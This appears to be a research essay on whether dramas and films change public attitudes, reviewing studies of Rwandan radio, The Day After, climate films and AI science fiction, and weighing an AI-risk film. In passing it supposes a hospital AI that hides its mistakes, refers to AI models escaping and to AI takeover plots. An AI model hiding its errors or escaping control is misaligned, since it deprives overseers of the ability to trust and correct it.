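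In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck grouped 12 communities into similar pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health and AIDS. Each community had 40 listeners. Research assistants visited every month for a year, brought drinks and played four 20-minute episodes each time, or 16 hours in total. Rwandans often listened to the radio in groups anyway, so this was closer to ordinary life than most media experiments.

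At the end, interviewers asked about personal beliefs, such as whether violence builds up gradually, and about social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do.

| Statement | Difference among *Musekeweya* listeners |
|---|---|
| **Norms** | |
| My children may marry outside our group | More agreement |
| It is not naive to trust people | More agreement |
| We should speak up when we disagree | More agreement |
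| I should talk about painful experiences | More agreement |
| There is mistrust in my community | No clear difference |
| **Beliefs** | |
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | No clear difference |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | No clear difference |
| Marriage between groups brings peace | No clear difference |
| Traumatised people can recover | Less agreement |

For example, *Musekeweya* listeners were no more convinced than the others that mixed marriages bring peace. But after a year of the drama, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group had about a 40% chance. The programme may have backfired on the causes of violence. It taught that ordinary people become violent through ordinary psychology, yet its listeners blamed "evil people" more often in group discussions (17% of comments, against 5%).

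One explanation is that the writers conveyed the norms through what the characters did, but had characters explain the other messages. A wise man lectured village leaders on the origins of violence, and a healer explained trauma to a patient. If Slater and Rouner are right, the lectures should have worked less well than the love affair. Another explanation is that there was little room for improvement, because both groups already agreed strongly that violence grows out of small acts, having lived through it.

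Paluck's distinction between norms and beliefs is also less clear than it looks. The statement about marriage is about what respondents would tell their own children, and "we should speak up" could easily count as a personal belief. Only the statement about mistrust describes how other people in the community behave, and responses to it did not change. Rahmani and colleagues pooled eight studies of perceived norms and found very little effect. So the drama may have changed what people were willing to say and do more than how they thought their neighbours behaved.

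The group discussions support that reading. People in both conditions said in private that there was mistrust in their community, but in front of their neighbours, 39% of comments from listeners to the health programme flatly denied it, compared with 7% from *Musekeweya* listeners. At a farewell party, Paluck also gave each community a portable stereo and recordings of the drama, and researchers discreetly noted how people decided to share them. The participants thought the study was over, so they had little reason to perform. *Musekeweya* listeners were more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate.

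With only twelve communities, one unusual village could noticeably affect the results. But the results are rare evidence that a drama can make people speak up without first changing what they believe.

### What a worried viewer could do

That result is relevant to AI because most Americans are already concerned about it. A drama that didn't change their beliefs would still be useful if it made it normal to bring up AI at work or question a candidate about it.

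The evidence is most limited on salience, meaning how important people think an issue is. Only four of the studies in the meta-analysis measured it. The average effect was positive, but the true effect could be zero or quite large.

An AI drama should be able to run as long as these programmes, though a long series is expensive to make. *Musekeweya* listeners spent 16 hours with the same villagers, and a ten-minute film is unlikely to have the same effect. It is harder to say whether an AI series would find an audience. People chose to watch *16 and Pregnant* for entertainment, but in Nigeria and Rwanda the researchers organised the screenings and listening sessions. Those experiments show how a drama affects people who sit through it. An AI series would also need a broadcaster willing to show it and viewers who stay after the first episode.

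The biggest difference is in what the programmes encouraged people to do. A *Shuga* viewer could take a test at a clinic and get the result. A teenager who had watched *16 and Pregnant* could use contraception. A *Musekeweya* listener could disagree with a village leader, which took courage but no special skill. In each case one person could act alone, or nearly alone, and would benefit or see a result.

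A viewer worried about AI has no equally clear action to take. The obvious request is to contact a legislator, but one letter will almost never decide a vote, and the sender will not find out whether it helped. This also makes the act hard to dramatise, because Bandura's theory requires the audience to see what follows from a character's behaviour. Viewers will not believe a plot in which the heroine writes to a senator who then stops a rogue AI, but if she writes and nothing happens, they will learn not to bother writing themselves.

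Fear makes this worse. Health psychologists have long argued that a frightening message works best when people also think they can do something effective about the threat. Otherwise they tend to calm themselves by avoiding the subject or deciding that the threat is exaggerated. The Minnesota truck driver who felt unable to control any of it was already near that point without having watched a new drama.

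Writers could avoid part of the problem by choosing actions that people take as a group. A series could follow nurses who find that their hospital's AI system has hidden its mistakes, and who refuse to use it until someone independent has tested it. Viewers would see people with ordinary jobs ask a question, meet resistance and win something believable. The same plot could introduce the idea that nobody fully controls these systems. But viewers may come away wanting only safer hospital software, and a rule about hospitals does little to prevent human extinction.

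A storyline about an engineer who reports a danger inside an AI company would be closer to the main risk, and the Rwandan results suggest that a drama can encourage dissent. But very few viewers work at such companies, so most could only admire the engineer and perhaps defend a real one who came forward. A film-maker who mainly wants to reach AI company employees could probably find a cheaper way than a television series.

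A series may also reach the screen two years after its writers start work. HIV clinics will still be open by then, but a bill on AI testing may have passed or failed, and the companies and models in the script may be out of date. The writers could leave the specific request out of the plot and let the broadcaster add it after each episode, when it knows which vote is coming up. The plot would then only have to make viewers believe that people like them take this kind of action, which is closer to what *Musekeweya* achieved than to what *Shuga* did.

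## Films about nuclear war and climate change

The American network ABC tried something close to this arrangement in November 1983 with *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. The film took no explicit side on weapons policy, and ABC followed it with a live discussion. But the first guest was President Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, who told viewers that the film's message was the basis of existing American policy.

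The film has a bigger reputation than that evening suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues list it with the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) among films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. Researchers studied both films, and the Hollywood climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), when they came out.

### *The Day After* and the public

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. According to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched it, more than half of American adults. The director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted it shown on television rather than in cinemas so that it would reach people who were not already persuaded. He had in mind "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on", referring to an old television comedy.

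Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, hoped to recruit these viewers. They obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. One group wanted to advertise a telephone number during the broadcast, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. The panel that followed the Shultz interview included the astronomer Carl Sagan, who favoured disarmament, but also Henry Kissinger and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Anyone planning an AI drama should expect the broadcaster to follow it with a similar interview and panel, perhaps with the head of an AI company in Shultz's place.

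In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed scores of studies of the film's effects and found large differences between outcomes.

| Outcome | After the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Salience of nuclear war | Rose clearly, then faded after several weeks |
| Expectations of the aftermath | More pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care and survival |
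| Worry | Rose somewhat for at least two weeks, though studies disagreed |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |
| Action | More people contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information |

The best-supported finding is that *The Day After* had no effect on policy views. Fiske cites 14 reports that found none, using national, local and classroom samples questioned from minutes to months after the broadcast. One reason is that 77% of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined it, which left few people to persuade. A film about AI could face the same limit, since most Americans already want the government to keep AI under control. *The Day After* also didn't discuss which policies would prevent a war.

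*The Day After* may even have helped President Reagan, whom its director meant to embarrass. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, describe national telephone surveys from before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to affect the answers. Views on nuclear arms did not change, but Reagan gained support. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency of people to back their leader when they feel threatened. Secretary of State George Shultz's appearance on television after the film may have contributed.

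Overpeck reports that the White House received thousands of calls from viewers and needed a day to count them, while Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to officials. Both descriptions are reasonable, because even 10,000 calls would be a lot for a switchboard but would come from only one viewer in 10,000.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. Many answers changed as much among non-viewers as among viewers. They concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to the film's impact. Fiske also attributes the temporary rise in salience more to media coverage than to the film itself.

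The coverage of the film makes its effect harder to measure. If the coverage changed the views of people who never watched, comparing them with viewers would understate the combined effect of the film and the coverage. But other news could also have changed both groups' views, such as the Soviet walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

Schofield and Pavelchak also found that once *The Day After* had aired, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they intended to try, especially if they had watched it. Fiske's review, which included earlier reports by the same two researchers, had found no overall effect on whether people felt able to help, so the evidence for a loss of confidence is mixed. Such a loss would matter because Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war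 often and believing that citizens could prevent it. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but it did little or nothing to strengthen their belief that citizens could prevent one.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) discusses surveys of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in government and more willing to take part in politics, while those who thought humanity would probably not survive tended to be less interested and to avoid politics. These are correlations, so despair may not have caused the withdrawal. Still, a film-maker who wants viewers to act has some reason to frighten them without convincing them that everyone is doomed.

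### Whether it changed Reagan's mind

The best-known claim about *The Day After* is that it changed Reagan's beliefs about nuclear policy, as Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) reports. David Craig, a television producer and academic, wrote a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War, and Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents a version of that argument. The usual evidence is Reagan's diary and the 1987 treaty he signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

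Reagan's diary entry for 10 October 1983 confirms that he watched a tape of the film at Camp David, found it very effective and was "greatly depressed". In response, he wrote that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent", which was already his policy, and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He didn't write that the film had changed his mind.

In his diary on 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by saying that it showed why the government must continue as it was. Shultz carried out that plan on television. Reagan may or may not have watched the broadcast. The only film he mentioned in his diary entry for 20 November was *Robin Hood*, with Errol Flynn, which he had seen that afternoon.

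Reagan's later actions also give little support to the strong version of the claim. Overpeck notes that Reagan continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe and sped up research on a shield against Soviet missiles, and concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. A delayed effect is possible. Reagan still recalled the film in his memoirs, and it may have deepened his existing hatred of nuclear war.

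However, a delayed effect would be hard to separate from the effects of other events. In early November 1983, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of an attack. Reagan described a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war in the same diary entry that dismisses the film as propaganda, and he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and no treaty was possible without a willing partner in Moscow. The film may have been one influence among several, but the diary doesn't show that it was decisive.

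Even if the film's effect on Reagan had been decisive, it would be a poor argument for reaching a mass audience. Reagan saw the film almost six weeks before the public did, so the public's reaction could not have caused his own. Showing him a videotape in private would have had the same effect. Like the adviser in the earlier comparison between a film and a set of briefings, he was one person whose action was worth millions of letters. The audience of 100 million mattered because it gave the administration a reason to answer the film in public, which it did by defending its existing policy.

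### *The Day After Tomorrow* and its ticket buyers

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, a giant wave sweeps through Manhattan and a new ice age follows. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, saw the trailers and arranged three national surveys. They took place a week before the film's release, three weeks after it and four months later.

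About a tenth of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. In an essay of the same name, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. Viewers were also more likely to expect intense weather, support climate policies and say they intended to change their own behaviour. These differences remained after Leiserowitz allowed for demographic and political factors.

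Such adjustments can account only for what the survey measured. Two people of the same age, education and party may still differ in how closely they follow climate news, and the one who follows it more closely may be more likely to buy a ticket.

Self-selection explains some of the more specific answers less convincingly. Viewers were more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age. Few people would have arrived at those ideas on their own, so viewers very probably learned them from the film. The film may also have caused the 11-point difference in concern, but that is less certain.

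Comparing people entering and leaving cinemas avoids much of this problem, because both groups chose to see the film. Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge made this comparison for *The Day After Tomorrow*. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that people leaving were willing to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing emissions than people entering, but were less likely to understand the science. The money was hypothetical, and respondents were probably influenced by what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

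The result on understanding is also a reason for caution in AI films. Climate scientists did not expect an ice age within days, and a viewer who learns from a film to expect one may later decide that the whole danger was invented. A drama in which an AI destroys the world in an afternoon would carry the same risk, though it might also worry viewers more in the short term.

Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have an impact "at scale". If the film caused the entire difference between viewers and everyone else, an eleven-point increase among a tenth of the population would raise national concern by 1.1 points, or more than two million adults. That would be a remarkable result for one summer film, but an ordinary national poll could not detect it. The essay doesn't report how many of the differences remained after four months.

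### *An Inconvenient Truth* and what viewers paid for

*An Inconvenient Truth* is largely a slide lecture by Al Gore, the former vice-president. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen tested whether the film changed behaviour and not just survey answers. He used records of 12,902 carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions. A typical offset cost about $100 and covered a year of the buyer's own emissions.

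Jacobsen compared postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away, the same kind of comparison that Kearney and Levine made for *16 and Pregnant*. In the two months after the film opened, purchases rose by about 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others. The parallel trends assumption looks safer here than in the dispute over teenage births. Purchases in the two groups of areas followed similar trends before the film opened, diverged while it was showing, and returned to their usual difference about three months after its release. The estimated effect also weakened with distance from a cinema, up to about 15 miles.

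The 50 percent increase came to about 182 extra offset purchases from one seller. Jacobsen estimated that if every seller had the same increase, the film led to 7,280 extra purchases nationwide, enough to cancel the emissions of about 5,500 American households for a year. The film earned about $22.5 million at American cinemas between June and September, or roughly 3.5 million tickets at the prices of the time. On those figures, about one viewer in 500 bought an offset because of the film.

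The effect did not last either. Offsets ran for a year, so buyers who remained committed should have bought another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no sign of a second rise in purchases. The seller emailed customers frequently but did not specifically remind them that their year was up. A reminder might have kept some of them and would have cost almost nothing compared with making the film.

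There is less evidence that the film changed what the country knew or believed. The polls in Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) show that concern rose, but mostly before the film's general release.

| Share of US adults who | March 2004 | March 2006 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal about global warming | 26% | 36% | 41% |
| Say they understand it very or fairly well | 68% | 74% | 76% |
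| Think its effects have already begun | 51% | 58% | 59% |

The film may have caused part of the five-point rise in worry during the year it came out, though each Gallup poll had a margin of error of three points. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, may have contributed to the earlier rise. Jacobsen mentions a larger change in Pew polls, in which the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. In Gallup's polls, the share who attributed warming to human causes was 61% in 2003, 58% in 2006 and 61% in 2007, so either the rise in Pew's polls was temporary or the two questions measured different things.

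Some people blame the film for turning climate change into a party issue, but the timing of changes in public opinion fits this account badly. Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, so Republicans who disliked him had an easy reason to dismiss the subject, and Jacobsen found that cinemas in liberal areas were more likely to show the film. However, Gallup found that Republican concern had already fallen when George W. Bush took office in 2001, and that by 2007 concern had recovered among supporters of both parties. The steep fall came later, during a recession and a fight in Congress over a climate bill. The share of Americans who believed that warming was happening dropped by 14 points between 2008 and 2010, according to surveys cited by Smith and Leiserowitz.

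Gore may still have made it easier for opponents to treat the issue as a Democratic one when that fight began. Jacobsen checked whether the film had a weaker effect on purchases of carbon offsets in conservative areas and found no sign that it did. The estimated effect was larger there, although the difference could be chance, and the buyers may have been those areas' liberal residents. None of this evidence can show how the film would have done with a Republican presenter, but the makers of an AI documentary would be wise to choose someone both sides can tolerate.

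### Whether viewers need memories of the danger

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After* to memories of cities bombed in the Second World War and to the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shown in school lessons, but nobody has such memories or pictures of an AI takeover.

*The Day After* made people think about nuclear war for several weeks, but the studies mostly did not find that it changed the policies they wanted. The film therefore had very little influence on public opinion for wartime memory to explain.

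Memories of war also don't explain whom the film affected. Its viewers were American, and the great majority had seen bombed cities only in pictures. Fiske found that the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from it. If lived experience had made the film powerful, it should have most strongly affected people old enough to remember the war. Fiske also found that Americans in general pictured nuclear war abstractly, as ruin and barren land, whereas survivors of Hiroshima described human suffering. For most viewers, the film seems to have supplied images they lacked.

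*The Day After Tomorrow* is harder for the argument to explain, since nobody has lived through a sudden ice age. Its viewers still came away believing that one was possible, and Balmford's cinema survey suggests that the film also made them more willing to pay for lower emissions. Leiserowitz thinks it mainly gave people concrete pictures of a danger they had thought of as slow and distant. Parts of the film were familiar, though, because everyone knows what a storm is and most Americans can recognise Manhattan.

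*An Inconvenient Truth* fits the argument better. It opened nine months after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Viewers' memories of the flood may have made Gore's lecture more persuasive, but there is no way to know how they would have responded without the hurricane.

These cases suggest that a film can raise concern, at least for a while, about a danger nobody has experienced if it shows the danger happening in a place people recognise. Real events probably help too, since focus groups found the escape of OpenAI's models more convincing than executives' warnings, and an AI film can now use such events. A film-maker would still have to connect a computer breaking into a company with the death of everyone on Earth, which is a bigger leap than from the bombing of Hiroshima to the bombing of Kansas City.

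### Reaching people who had not gone looking

*The Day After* is the best example here of a film that reached people who would not have chosen its subject. Craig told GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that, because it was fiction, the film reached more people than news programmes about the arms race. It was free and on a channel people already watched, and there was little else to watch. It also seems to have had the most effect on people whom written arguments tend to miss, since the salience of nuclear war and worry about it rose more among less-educated viewers.

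The film reached more people partly because its opponents drew attention to it. Conservatives attacked it for weeks, psychologists warned parents about it, and the audience was tens of millions larger than expected. Even people who had not watched it then heard about nuclear war from newspapers and neighbours. An AI film could benefit in the same way if a technology company attacked it, though film-makers cannot count on that.

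No broadcaster can easily repeat this now. The Open University's *The Day After 40 Years On* points out that the old network audience has dispersed and that broadcasts which everyone discusses the next day have become rare. A streaming service can still reach a very large audience, but each viewer has to pick the film from thousands of others. *Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire in which politicians and journalists ignore an approaching comet. Netflix counted about 152 million hours of viewing in one week, or some 65 million complete viewings worldwide. The comet stands for climate change, which the characters do not discuss, so people could choose the film for its famous cast without wanting to hear about the climate. They could also finish it without making the connection, and viewing hours don't measure how many did.

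The two climate films shown in cinemas attracted very different audiences. *The Day After Tomorrow* drew a tenth of the US population, many of whom presumably came for the disaster scenes. *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's filmed lecture, sold about one ticket for every hundred Americans. Jacobsen quotes a *Time* article which joked that the converted had gone to see Gore while everyone else went to *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Gore's film was far more accurate about the science, but the disaster film was more likely to reach people who had never thought about climate change. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI released in cinemas, faces the same difficulty in reaching people who aren't already interested in its subject.

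People whom a film reaches may start looking for information before they see it. Hart and Leiserowitz studied traffic to six climate websites around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, and Leiserowitz's essay summarises the results. Interest rose ten days before the film opened and stayed high until 19 days after. Some organisations did not put up their pages for newcomers until the day of release, so they missed about a third of the period when newcomers were most likely to visit.

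## Science fiction about hostile machines

Most Americans have seen an AI takeover in a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet has started a nuclear war and built robots to kill the survivors. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world.

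Many people think films about hostile machines made an AI takeover familiar and easy to picture, so AI safety advocates don't have to explain the idea from scratch. Many others think the films tied the idea to killer robots and gave people an easy reason to dismiss it.

### Easy to picture, hard to expect

Interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, reported in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), give some support to both views. Half the students were interviewed in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 liked science fiction. Each student imagined a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately described the future they expected.

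The students easily described bad futures of uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third of them at some point just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their good futures were mostly vague, or resembled the present with better household appliances. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it.

But the students mostly didn't expect the futures they could picture so well. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated something true. They typically placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away, which gives people little reason to contact a legislator this year. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they had become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots,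 but they did not test this.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. Some thought AI's rapid progress made the films more believable, while others thought that using AI showed how exaggerated the films were.

Few people's first thought about AI is a takeover. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. People seem to draw on such films mainly when asked to imagine a bad future.

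### The University of Texas survey

Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas looked for a link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), they surveyed 1,222 American adults in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. They used earlier focus groups with students and staff to write the questions.

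Respondents ticked what they thought AI could do and where they got their information about AI. About half ticked "replace human jobs", and 19% ticked "take over the world". People who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news. The survey format may explain some of these links, because a person who ticks many boxes in one list will probably tick many in the next.

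Nader and colleagues found larger differences between people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically and people who thought it did not. The percentages below come from their published counts, which exclude people with no clear opinion.

| Belief about real AI | Think entertainment shows AI realistically | Think it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
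| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an affectionate relationship with one | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

These differences are smaller than the paper makes them sound. It describes people who found the portrayals realistic as nearly four times more likely to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, but that figure compares odds, meaning the number who said yes divided by the number who said no. The odds were 153 to 208 among people who found the portrayals realistic and 23 to 126 in the other group. This means 42% of the first group and 15% of the second said yes, so the first group was a little under three times as likely to do so.

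The difference in belief in a takeover could easily be due to chance. A standard test on the published counts shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 19% of the time. Nader and colleagues report 0.5%, possibly because their test included people with no clear opinion.

Even a solid correlation would not show that films had changed anyone's beliefs, because someone who already thinks AI could take over the world has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. The question about realism also covered entertainment in general, so one person may have been thinking of Skynet and another of the friendly robot in *Wall-E*. That could help explain why people who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI, the opposite of what either view of the films would suggest.

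### Experiments with killer robots

Randomised experiments on the subject have so far found little effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran one within the March 2020 survey. Participants read a definition of AI, and some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. Each participant saw either no pictures or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains (Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron from the *Avengers* films).

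The pictures alone did not change support for AI, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among people who saw virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence. Putting a picture of the Terminator at the top of an article therefore probably changes few opinions about AI. The experiment did not measure whether the picture made the warning seem sillier, which many advocates worry about.

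Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They report in Good Authority that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Asking people first which science fiction films they had seen made no overall difference either. Only people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the survey reminded them of the films first.

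Science fiction fans are not generally hostile to AI. In a 2020 survey reported by the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who did not watch the genre. Selective exposure is a more likely explanation for this gap than stories about hostile machines making people like AI.

Brewer and colleagues partly dealt with this by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in support for AI. It was linked to growing support among people who followed technology news and to falling support among people who often talked about technology. These combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes, but they suggest a film's effect may depend on what viewers read and discuss afterwards.

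All these studies have trouble finding people whom the films have not reached. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." As with *The Day After*, comparing viewers with non-viewers will miss the film's influence on people who haven't seen it. A picture of a Terminator will also do little to someone who has known the character since childhood. The studies therefore show that a little more exposure changes little, but they can't show what decades of exposure have done. The effect of a little more exposure is the relevant one for someone planning another film about a hostile robot.

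People's own accounts of how much films influenced them are not a reliable measure of that influence. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), 67.5% of 151 students at an Indian university called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. In Budapest, seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them brought it up anyway.

### *Black Mirror* in public arguments

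People now use *Black Mirror*, a British series about technology going wrong, as a quick way to object to a new product. *Black Mirror?* (2026) examined online comments about wearable devices that record a person's life and process it with AI. Many commenters compared the devices to the series ("Straight out of Black Mirror" was typical) or to George Orwell's *1984*, without discussing how the devices worked.

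When the New York police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of the series in which similar machines hunt people. According to Nader and colleagues, City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and the contract ended in April 2021.

Neither example shows that *Black Mirror* changed anyone's mind, and New Yorkers might have objected to police robots without the episode. But the series gave people who objected a way to explain why in a few words, partly because the real robot looked like the one on television. A language model running in a data centre has no visible form, so a film about one would have to give viewers some other way to recognise the danger.

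### *Writing Doom*

In Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* (2024), the writers of a television show have to make the villain of their next season an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A newcomer to the team helps them work out how.

Setting a story among television writers is a clever way to include explanations without a lecture, because the characters have to argue about what a villain wants and how anyone could beat it. They can also raise a sceptical viewer's objections without seeming to interrupt the story. The disadvantage is that viewers only watch people discuss a disaster, whereas *The Day After* showed one happening to people.

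*Writing Doom* won a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* says the contest was meant to give $50,000 to five winners, but the organisers liked the film so much that they added a $20,000 grand prize. They praised it for delivering the contest's key message in an entertaining way. They also warned entrants that their audience might be sceptical, and included *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in the suggested reading. Because the organisers already believed the message, their praise for the film is weak evidence that it would persuade someone who didn't.

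The film had about 507,000 views when a forum commenter checked. That is a lot for a short film about AI risk, but nobody seems to have measured how many viewers were new to the subject or changed their minds. Shepherd also lacks such data. In a post about *Seat at the Table*, a later short film for people who know fairly little about AI, she asked readers to show it to such people and report their reactions. She had found similar anecdotes about *Writing Doom* extremely helpful.

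Shepherd also wrote that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating", and planned a different approach for her next project. The evidence that such stories demotivate people is mixed. Some people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after *The Day After*, but *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. The fiction did make them more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. None of the experiments was about AI, but a film-maker who shows a company about to kill everyone should probably also show people stopping it peacefully.

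### The proposal for a blockbuster

The LessWrong post *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* argues that a well-made film ending in humanity's destruction may be the only way to change public opinion about AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). According to the post, the public knows only *Terminator*-style dangers and dismisses them, and articles about instrumental convergence won't convince anyone. It argues that a change in opinion would give legislators a reason to require safety tests, and that China might negotiate if it saw that Americans were really afraid.

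The proposal relies on the same precedents that other advocates cite, including the claim that *The Day After* helped change Reagan's policy, which his diary does little to support. It also credits *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, with starting policy debates after a screening at the United Nations, but countries were discussing autonomous weapons there before the film came out.

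The proposed film would begin in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents and flawed chatbots, while the rest of the world worries about wars and celebrities. Progress would build slowly, and the world would end only in the last few minutes, to show how exponential growth takes people by surprise. The companies and their leaders would closely resemble real ones, and the script would mention specific policies, such as mandatory testing.

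One commenter asked whether the field could afford to make a film, having heard that the total budget for alignment work was around $150 million. Another answered that Hollywood was the obvious source of money. A third had already linked to news of two films in production: *Alignment*, a thriller about a rogue AI directed by Joe Wright, and an AI thriller involving Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Anne Hathaway and Rian Johnson. Studio money would solve the budget problem, but the studio would then decide how the film ended.

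Studios were already making films about AI out of control. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons. The film grossed nearly $600 million worldwide. *M3GAN 2.0*, which features a rogue military robot, came out a month later and grossed about $40 million. An AI villain doesn't guarantee an audience, and many people presumably went to *Mission: Impossible* for Tom Cruise's stunts. Ticket sales also don't measure whether the films made anyone more worried about real AI.

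### Accuracy against drama

Nader and colleagues' figures don't really support their suggestion that films seem more realistic when they show both good and bad sides of AI. Fifty-one percent of respondents said *Star Wars* showed a mix, but 52% called its portrayal of AI unrealistic. Only 40% said *Black Mirror* showed a mix, yet 57% called it realistic, the highest share for any title. Viewers may care more about whether a story's world looks like their own, in which case starting the blockbuster in 2025 is a good idea. That opening is already dated, though clumsy chatbots could now show viewers how quickly things have changed.

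A film also needs something to show. The blockbuster proposal rules out anything like the Terminator or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but then suggests killing people with drones that spray biological weapons, which are still killer robots. Viewers would find drones more believable than a metal skeleton because drones exist, but they might leave wanting to ban armed drones rather than limit the AI that controls them.

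The AI's motive raises a similar problem. An AI that hates people makes an easy villain, but AI safety researchers worry more about one that pursues a badly chosen goal. One commenter on the proposal thought such an AI might be even scarier. People can understand the idea without much help. A member of the Texas focus groups imagined an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" that destroyed the world while trying to optimise some product. But such an AI is harder to build scenes around, because it has no quarrel with the hero and no reason to explain itself.

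The ending is the hardest part to get right. If the AI is far more capable than people, the heroes can't believably beat it once it has escaped, but audiences expect them to have a chance. Another commenter suggested a story in which a narrator rewinds time whenever humanity dies. An ordinary person tries alignment research, then protest, then calling politicians, and the world ends each time. The film would stop during a negotiation over whether countries will use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The time travel is openly magical, so it needn't make the AI less realistic, and the heroes' best chance comes before anyone builds the machine. But viewers would spend most of the film watching protests and calls to politicians fail, and might reasonably decide not to bother with either.

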